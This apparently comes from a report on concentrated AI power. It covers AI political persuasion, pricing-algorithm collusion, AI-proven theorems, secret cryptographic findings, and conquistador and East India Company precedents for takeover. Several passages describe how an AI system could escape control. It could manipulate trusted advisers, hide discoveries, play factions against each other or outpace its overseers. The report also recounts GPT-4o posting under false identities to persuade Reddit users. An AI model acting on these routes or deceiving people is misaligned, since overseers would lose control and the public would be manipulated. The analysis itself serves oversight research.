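American campaigns had a strong incentive to use persuasive AI if it worked. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads, and Republicans did badly in the elections. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that the campaigns acknowledged the ads hadn't been very effective. Republican strategists quoted in Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

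The total is almost certainly too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) says its researchers found such ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers, and watching for AI-made images in the ads they already tracked. They had found 164 by early September and described this as an undercount. A study cited in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) found that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer. Outsiders therefore had trouble identifying which ads used AI, a necessary step before studying the ads' effects.

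Chatbots that text voters are closer to the laboratory studies than advertisements with AI-made pictures are, because voters can argue with a chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI", used one of these systems.

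Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied. Suppose that each of them had moved as much as people did in the open conversation about basic income. The average effect on everyone the campaign targeted would then be

0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points.

If the campaign texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would reply and about 357 would change their minds, or about one in every 280 contacted. This estimate is generous because paid participants have a reason to keep reading, and voters know more about candidates than about basic income. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more. If only this group changed their minds at the same rate, the campaign would gain 36 to 71 supporters. That could still matter in a very close race (George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000), but it falls far short of control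 over an electorate.

The cost figures lead to a similar conclusion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. By this estimate, traditional methods cost 1.3 to 2.1 times as much as AI. The difference is not larger because, although AI writes almost for free, it has done little to reduce the high cost of getting people's attention.

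Tadepalli finds the polls the most compelling evidence that AI messages did not change many minds. If they had, Republicans should have done better than their polls, because their side bought most of the ads. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence, because polls miss by that much even without AI persuasion. In 2020 they overstated Joe Biden's national lead by about four points. Errors of that size would hide an effect of 0.36 points. Polls also include the effect of any ad that ran before the interviews, so a polling error could reveal persuasion only in the last days of the campaign. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. The result does make a very large late swing caused by AI unlikely, but few researchers expected one.

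### Foreign influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns. Since May 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert propaganda operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. The first report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one small community, to 6, for campaigns that provoke a policy response or a call for violence. None scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

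That report is old evidence about a fast-changing technology, and it predates the models that beat champion debaters. The pattern seems to have continued for at least another year. When OpenAI published more cases in June 2025, its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that AI generally hadn't brought the operations more engagement. But OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and it might never catch one that persuaded people quietly or used a downloadable model on its own computers.

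Companies and their supporters may try the same methods. Tadepalli mentions an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, and he is probably right, though nobody measured their effect.

### What a more capable persuader might do differently

Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, accepts much of this record. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's persuasive ability in the broad sense lies between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional. One reason, given in a follow-up essay, is that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI much less eagerly than software companies. If AI outsold salespeople, someone would presumably have noticed the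 extra revenue.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch expects AI to exceed the best human persuaders and thinks experiments with single conversations measure too little. Linch compares AI with statesmen and founders of religions, who build relationships and movements over years. Persuasion in this sense also includes changing what people expect others to do. For example, a general who privately opposes a coup may join it out of self-preservation, without changing any political opinion, after coming to believe that all the other generals support it.

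A persuasive AI might not need to seek attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people would trust such a system because trusting it had nearly always served them well, not because it acted like a salesman, and that they would struggle to notice the one piece of advice that was off. An AI that people already consulted would avoid the main obstacle in the midterms, which was getting people to reply. In the calculation above, 1.7 per cent of people replied. If a committee had to read every report from its AI adviser, the figure would be 100 per cent, and the same assumed effect would be 21 points instead of 0.36. Committee members may well be harder to persuade than volunteers, and they can ask other advisers, but they couldn't simply ignore the AI.

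*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that companies with widely used AI services, such as OpenAI, offer enormous leverage to anyone who controls them and wants power. It also suggests that machines may have less room to surpass humans at persuasion, because persuading others has helped people have children for a very long time and evolution may already have made humans good at it.

Some of these ideas have been at least partly tested. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly put GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, its anonymous accounts did about as well as the top 2 per cent of users. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash over experimenting on users without their consent. The study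 is the best evidence that the laboratory results can carry over to real life, at least among people who seek out debate.

Researchers have also tested the effect of controlling what a platform shows. In a *Science* study, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find hostile partisan posts in the X feeds of more than 1,200 volunteers, and moved those posts up or down for ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Velez and colleagues showed every group their news story and suggested topics, so they didn't measure how these features affected opinions. But in only three weeks, the features nearly doubled the share of the covert group who read about basic income. Whoever designs the home page can create opportunities to persuade that a chatbot would get only if the user raised the topic.

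| Route | Nearest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to speak | Covert accounts on a debating forum | Places where nobody has asked for an argument |
| A long relationship | Twelve weeks with one assistant, eight of them biased | Years of dependence, or deliberate emotional attachment |
| Running a platform | Reordered feeds for ten days | A feed that an AI system controls for years |
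| Targeting a few officials | None of these studies | Nearly everything |
| Changing what people expect others to do | None of these studies | Nearly everything |

The routes that matter most for a takeover or a coup are untested, so the weak results among voters can't settle whether persuasion could bring one about. They do count against the scenario in which a superintelligence persuades a whole population by sending it messages. For the people who work closely with AI systems, the social-media pilot is probably a better guide than the midterms.

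### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software can work without attracting anyone's attention. Drivers need petrol whatever they think of the program that sets its price. German petrol stations must report every price change to the competition authority, which makes their market unusually easy to study.

Pricing programs became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had no list of the stations that bought one, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. A station that began to change its prices more often, in smaller steps, and to react faster to its rivals had probably started using a program.

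Stations that adopted the software might have differed from the others anyway. A station owner on a street with growing traffic, for example, might both buy the software and raise prices. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the adoption rate across a station's brand, which depends largely on head office and much less on conditions on one street.

They found that adoption raised margins (the difference between the price and the wholesale cost) by about 9 per cent on average. Stations without a nearby competitor saw no increase, although they should have gained too if the programs had just been better at judging what drivers would pay. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't rise when only one adopted the software, but they rose by about 28 per cent when both did. The increase began roughly a year after the second station adopted. This is what one would expect if the programs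 had slowly learned not to undercut each other, as similar programs did in simulations.

The evidence is indirect, because the researchers never saw the software at work and had to infer who used it. But it is hard to think of an explanation other than algorithmic collusion that fits the findings on the monopolists, the pairs and the delay equally well. The evidence also partly answers the complaint that such collusion occurs only in artificial markets.

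Drivers would have struggled to notice a 28 per cent increase in a station's margin. If a litre costs €1.40 and the margin is 8 cents, the increase adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.6 per cent of the price, which is easily lost among ordinary changes in the price of oil. Detecting it took detailed records from thousands of stations and a comparison between different kinds of local market. One station's accounts or one program's code might have shown nothing unusual.

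The remedy is less clear. The study offers no evidence that station owners had agreed on anything, so it could not support an ordinary cartel case. Public price records let economists find the problem, but they may also make it easier for programs to track rivals' prices and respond to cuts. Restricting the data might weaken the collusion but also remove the means of detecting it. Giving the regulator a full record and competitors a delayed or less detailed version would avoid some of that conflict, though drivers who compare prices on their phones would also get less useful data.

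### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that recommends rents to landlords. Many competing landlords used it and supplied it with private information, such as the rents their tenants actually paid and how many of their flats were empty. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software might be pushing rents up. The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords were sharing confidential data through the company instead of competing. The government later added six large landlords to the case.

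RealPage denied breaking the law and argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, which sometimes lowered rents. Some evidence supports this defence. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in good times but also cut them more in bad times, as a useful tool should. It also found signs that rents were higher where more landlords used such software, which better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain. The software could have both helped landlords respond to the market and reduced competition between them.

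Investigators had much more evidence than the economists in Germany. They could draw on RealPage's contracts, internal messages, meetings with customers and a database of information that landlords would normally have kept from one another. The case therefore didn't depend on showing that two independent programs had learned to cooperate, and long-standing law on sharing information between competitors could cover it.

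In November 2025 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage that would bar its software from using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents. Any such data used to train its models would have to be at least twelve months old, and the models couldn't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company also agreed to remove or redesign features that had limited price cuts, to accept a court-appointed monitor, and to help the government against the remaining landlords. It paid no fine to the government and admitted no wrongdoing. In October 2025, more than two dozen defendants in a separate class action by tenants had agreed to pay over $140 million in total.

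The settlement came slowly, 37 months after the ProPublica report, but journalists, prosecutors and tenants did force changes on a company whose software few renters knew existed. The remedy was also practical, because a monitor can check the age and source of the data going into a model without understanding every calculation inside it.

It would do less about programs like those at the German petrol stations, which could learn from prices that anyone can read.

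## AI discoveries that few people understand or see

The monitor in the RealPage settlement can check where a model's data came from without following its calculations. Mathematicians can go further and confirm that a proof is correct without understanding it. This ability became important in 2026 because AI systems began to solve famous open problems faster than people could read the solutions.

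### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement, then gives a proof in which every step follows from earlier steps, definitions or a few basic axioms. A small program at Lean's core, the *kernel*, rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The check works the same way even if the proof is enormously long and nobody knows how an AI system came up with it. People mainly have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to read in full.

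They also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone forgot to write "positive", Lean would accept a disproof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the counting numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician expects. An author can also add an assumption as an extra axiom, so a careful reader asks Lean to list the axioms that a proof used. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, warns that this kind of checking often takes human experts. Checking the statement and axioms is still far less work than reading the proof.

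In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which every point in a network needs a colour, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find. Choosing one point's colour forces its neighbours' colours, and so on, so there are only as many possibilities to try as there are colours. But the conjecture implies that, with enough colours, it is *NP-hard* to tell a puzzle where some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1 per cent. NP-hard means, roughly, that no fast method works in every case unless many other problems that seem hopeless are easy too.

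The result means that, for many practical problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Someone with no training in the subject could rerun the Lean check and learn that the conjecture is true without understanding why.

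### Thirty-two problems in six months

The Unique Games proof was one of many. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record was four in a year, so the new pace is 16 times as fast. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

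Some discoveries are easy to check by hand. For example, a single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture that something never happens. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, such counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the rest are general arguments, and checking one can take a very different amount of work from understanding it.

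OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release offered full solutions to 63 per cent of them and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About 156 of the 372 came with a complete Lean proof. People still had to read and check the other 216 or so. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs because of serious errors, and 14 others needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

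The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. A specialist who needed two weeks to understand each paper would take more than 14 years to get through them all. There are thousands of mathematicians, so together they could handle this batch, but they would have to put their own work aside, and more batches would probably arrive in the meantime.

### What a correct proof doesn't settle

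Some mathematicians object that correct proofs aren't the point of their subject. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding, and reports a worry that AI companies' publicity distorts that goal. In *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article from the UK's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze also calls human understanding the goal of research.

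There is a practical argument for their view. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of them useful. If people left the understanding to AI systems as well, they would know that a theorem was true but have to ask a machine what followed from it. Lean could check the machine's next theorem, but not whether the machine had left out a more important one.

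A proof checker also doesn't affect who chooses the questions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, roughly 9 per cent. AI systems also help decide which problems count as important. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs, with the most weight on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its editors say the ranking is not an expert consensus. By Leech and colleagues' count, the October release included 90 of these 500 problems, so models had both solved the problems and judged their importance.

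Problems whose solutions a computer can check may also get more attention than they deserve. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on an open problem, lists 57,410 problems and accepts only solutions that pass a proof checker. Only 1,939 of the problems, or about 3 per cent, were already written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A vague but fruitful question, such as why two distant fields keep producing similar formulas, doesn't obviously fit on such a list.

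A proof's correctness also doesn't settle who gets credit for it. When an AI system finds a proof by building on published work, the credit could go to the system, its developer or the people whose work it used. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves credit for people. The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* reports that the declaration's supporters also object to AI companies using published research without consent and bypassing peer review.

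Finally, a company can publish a proof but keep its method secret. OpenAI supplied its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, along with a compressed summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders could check those results but would struggle to reproduce the process behind the rest.

Mathematicians have little power to demand more from AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release partly because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson notes that many people mocked this, and he imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who sent him pages of strange new identities. The mockery seems fair in one respect, since nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. But Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. They have some influence, mainly because the companies clearly want their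 admiration.

### The weaknesses that nobody would name

The mathematical results were public, even if few people understood them. AI companies kept their discoveries in cryptography secret, though specialists could presumably have understood them.

Much encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to undo. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Programmers can fix a mistake in one piece of software, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every product that depends on it, and fixing it may require replacing the whole method.

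At first Anthropic published what it found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic released papers describing an attack on lattices, the mathematics behind new *post-quantum* encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it.

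Other findings concerned cryptography already in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing these findings privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

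The Information reported that in mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to keep the company's AI away from mathematics that might undermine encryption. Chen apparently feared that success could "melt the internet". Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

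The next day The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. On 8 December the NSA said that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). So the public still doesn't know exactly what the agency asked for, or whether any company stopped its research.

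Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they didn't affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, and they did not announce a pause.

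### What secrecy gives to those who know

Few outsiders could judge any of this. The government didn't name the affected algorithms, and experts who knew more had apparently promised to keep quiet, as Soghoian (2026) describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. If they spoke, they risked losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers.

| Who | What they knew by 5 December |
|---|---|
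| Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own company's findings and methods |
| The NSA and other US officials | What the companies had told them |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and some experts | At least part of it, in confidence |
| Everyone else | That some cryptography in use had weaknesses, but not which or how serious |

People guessed at what the findings were. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised the public to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used kinds of encryption (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The Financial Times' sources said the findings didn't compromise the usual version of RSA. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard that a common elliptic curve was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" even for weaknesses that nobody can exploit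 in practice. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Anyone who knew the facts in advance could have profited from these price changes.

Advance knowledge also helps people protect themselves. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and replacing its encryption will take four. Records it sends just before the change will still be sensitive 14 years from now, so a practical attack before then would expose some of them. To decide how much to spend on moving faster, the hospital needs a rough idea of when such an attack will be possible. The companies and the NSA know more about this than the hospital does. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are sharing this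 advantage by urging everyone else to hurry too, but others have to take the reason largely on trust.

Secrecy was probably right in this case, at least for the methods, since publishing them could have helped criminals before anyone had time to respond. VandeHei calls the government's approach smart and proactive. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". The companies therefore faced some oversight, but the overseer also acted in secret and had its own interest, because a code-breaking agency can use a weakness as well as fix it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept quiet, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

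This case fits the worry that a few people could control what AI discovers. It would have gone differently if an AI system with its own aims had found a weakness and hidden it, because the researchers could not have reported it and the NSA could not have discussed it.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust cryptographic systems because they have survived attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. A pause might therefore let an adversary find a weakness first. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument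 doesn't depend on that interest.

She is probably right that such secrets won't last. Suppose three other groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance per month of finding the same weakness. After six months, the chance that at least one has found it is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. A secret that others find this quickly gives its owner only a short lead, which makes a decisive strategic advantage from a single discovery somewhat less likely. But a company that kept making discoveries could always hold a few that nobody else had. Several rivals might also know a secret that the public doesn't. If research continues at full speed and disclosure stays restricted, as Goldwasser's position allows, the number of such secrets could grow.

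Cryptography offers a modest remedy. A company can publish a *hash* of a confidential report, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents and that practically no other document would match. If the report is released years later, anyone can confirm that it had already been written when the hash was published. An inquiry could then check when the company knew, and nobody would have to publish a dangerous method today. This wouldn't help if the company never wrote the report or never released it.

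### Discoveries that need a laboratory

Mathematics and cryptography largely avoid the slow experiments that limit AI in other fields, because researchers can answer questions by thinking and computing alone. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the project becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. When *s* is 100, a project that is all thinking becomes 100 times as fast, but one that is a fifth thinking becomes only about 1.25 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking wouldn't add much.

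Faster thinking would mostly add more untested ideas, so later stages such as testing and checking would become the bottleneck. Outsiders would also have more to notice, as with a secret weapons programme.

AI can still influence science despite these limits. Suppose AI suggests a thousand drugs and laboratories can test only fifty. Whoever ranks the thousand largely decides which drugs patients might eventually get, and nobody will learn much about the other 950. If scientists let AI do the ranking because they don't have time to read all the proposals, the shortage of laboratories increases AI's influence.

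Reading is a bottleneck too. Suppose scientists post 42,000 papers in a month. Reading each one for fifteen minutes would take about 70 people working full time that month.

A website that hosts papers could limit how many each person submits, but readers would still have to find the ones that matter. A limit would also barely constrain an AI company, which can post hundreds of results on its own page, as OpenAI did in October, and still expect plenty of attention.

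### Proof checking in medicine, economics and policy

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions in any subject, but not that the assumptions are true of the world. For example, it could verify the mathematics behind a dosing formula, but not that the drug works or that a hospital recorded the side effects honestly.

Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work. A randomised trial can show that a treatment helps even if its inventor, human or machine, can't explain why. But a trial needs patients and time, and it covers only the outcomes its designers chose to measure.

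Lean could check many economic theorems, such as the one showing that bidders in a certain kind of auction do best by bidding honestly. That theorem assumes that bidders don't collude, which the pricing experiments suggest may not hold for AI systems. Trials are also often impractical in economic policy. A government can try a job-training scheme in a few towns, but it can't try a different central bank in only half the country.

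Suppose a superintelligent adviser proposed a new system of taxes and benefits. Under many existing systems, some people who earn an extra £100 lose £60 in benefits and pay £50 in tax, so they end up £10 worse off. Lean could check a proof that this would never happen to anyone under the new rules, however complicated, and members of parliament could rely on the proof without reading it. They would still have to predict whether more people would take jobs, and decide how much to spend on helping those who didn't.

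## Historical cases of small groups and companies escaping control

People who think about AI takeovers look to history because no experiment can show whether a small group with better tools could take over a country. The best-known precedents are the conquests led by a few Spaniards and Portuguese in the early 1500s. The English East India Company is a closer precedent for a business that escapes its overseers, though the British state eventually took its power away.

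### Three conquests

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes take control of a large region. (Kokotajlo later helped to write *AI 2027*.)

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. Two years after landing, he and his local allies captured the capital.

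Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor that he came in peace, took him hostage at their meeting, and ruled through him and later through puppets. The Spanish needed another 40 years to put down the last resistance. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

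All three started with a tiny share of the world's resources and had to learn much about their opponents along the way. They also spent much of their time fighting or plotting against their own countrymen. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might not need miraculous weapons to take over. In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next, so the invader never has to fight everybody at once. An AI system might advise one human faction against another and end up in charge of both.

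### Allies, steel and disease

Historians have become wary of crediting the Spanish conquests to a few Spaniards. Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review of eight books on the conquests, calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards beat huge empires, because they didn't do it alone. Ramírez's *Conquest and the Aztecs* (2024) says Indigenous allies made up as much as 99 per cent of the Spanish-directed force that besieged Tenochtitlan. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* says native people saw the war as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

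Kokotajlo's argument is compatible with much of this, since he also thinks allies were crucial. Cities such as Tlaxcala chose to ally with the Spaniards because they wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and some groups were better off for a while afterwards. Then the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. The AI parallel would be a political party or an army that uses an AI system to beat its rivals and later finds that it can't remove the system.

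Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish advantage was real but far from overwhelming. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, thinks it was large enough to make an eventual Spanish victory inevitable. Metal armour stopped most arrows, and three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Townsend argues that this advantage also kept the Spaniards' allies loyal, because no village could protect its families from mounted raiders.

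The Spaniards' ships mattered even more than their weapons because the ships could keep bringing men and supplies. Cortés landed with about 500 Spaniards. In 1520, 400 to 600 Spaniards died fleeing the capital, yet he counted about 900 in April 1521, so at least 800 more must have joined him after the landing. The popular image of 500 men conquering Mexico is therefore wrong, even counting only the Spaniards.

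If Townsend is right, Mexico is a precedent for what a wide gap in military technology can do, but it is little evidence of what a narrow one can do. Afonso's campaign is better evidence for Kokotajlo's claim, but it achieved less. London Review Bookshop's *Empires of the Weak*, a summary of J. C. Sharman's book, says that Europeans in this period generally deferred to strong Asian states and controlled the sea largely because those states took little interest in it. Afonso wanted only ports, so his success doesn't show that he could have taken an empire.

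The role of disease is harder to judge. SuperSummary, a study guide to Restall's book, lists five factors that Restall thinks explain the outcome, starting with epidemics and then divisions among native peoples. After readers raised the point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. Townsend also doubts that disease was decisive in Mexico, because it struck the Spaniards' allies as well as the Aztecs. In Peru, though, Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Afonso had neither to help him, but the caveat still seems reasonable when generalising from the two American cases.

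### The six assumptions in the 1500s

The argument that AI power could escape accountability draws on six assumptions. One is that the actor has a motive, and all three commanders clearly had one. The table shows how well the other five assumptions hold for them.

| Assumption | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wide ability gap | In weapons and ships, not in intelligence | In weapons and ships, not in intelligence | No; somewhat better ships, armour and guns |
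| Ability converts into power | Yes, with local allies | Yes, with a hostage and local allies | Yes, in ports but not far inland |
| Access to money, machines and people | Mostly gained on the spot | Mostly gained on the spot | Some from home, some from local allies |
| Concealment or incomprehension | Partly | Yes; he hid his plan | No clear sign of it |
| No effective rival | No, but his rivals were divided | No, but his rivals were divided | No, but few contested the sea |

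All three faced powerful opponents from the start. They won because those opponents didn't act together, so the number of rivals is a poor measure of safety. A dozen AI companies and governments might all be strong enough to stop a takeover and still fail to, if some of them expected to profit from it.

According to Townsend, the Aztec emperor Moctezuma had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record how many men, horses and boats the Spaniards had, and messengers then reported on their march inland. But he couldn't learn from these reports how many more ships would follow, or that printed books were already spreading news of the Americas across Europe. Inspectors with complete records of an AI system's behaviour could be in a similar position if they didn't know what the records meant.

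Cortés's king, Charles V, knew less about the expedition than Moctezuma did, because he was an ocean away and couldn't easily check Cortés's reports. Cortés wrote to him that he had arrested Moctezuma within about a week of reaching the capital and had governed through him for months. Townsend argues that the arrest probably came about five months later, and that Cortés had a reason to misreport it. Charles could legally annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war, so the letters had to show Moctezuma submitting before any rebellion.

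### The company that taxed Bengal

English merchants founded the East India Company under a royal charter in 1600. Its shareholders met every quarter, and its directors met three times a week in London. In 1757 its forces under Robert Clive won control of Bengal, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect the province's taxes from the Mughal emperor. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022), it was then taxing about 10 million people, twice the population of England. According to ThePrint, the Company's army had some 260,000 men, about twice as many as Britain's, and they swore their oath to the Company instead of the Crown.

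Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 East India Company meetings between 1678 and 1795. After the conquest of Bengal, the directors increasingly described the Company's power to rule as its own right rather than a privilege granted by the Crown and Parliament.

The directors also had trouble controlling their officials. A letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for a governor to start a war and make peace. In 1782 Parliament asked the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general, for what it considered the unlawful imprisonment of an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August, but by October Hastings had gained ground in a war, and the Company withdrew the order.

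Because of the distance, the directors also knew little about what was happening in India. When a 1784 law required them to cut unnecessary posts there, they admitted that they often couldn't find out what the posts were worth, and left the first decision to Hastings. They had also told him to stay out of disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning Indian rulers, but he got involved in one in Delhi anyway. His excuse was that the Mughal emperor's authority was too fragile for the emperor to count as a Country Power.

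An AI system could create a similar delay through speed rather than distance. If it worked 50 times as fast as its overseers, it would do ten months of work at their pace in about six days, so a board that met weekly would be about as far behind as the directors in London were.

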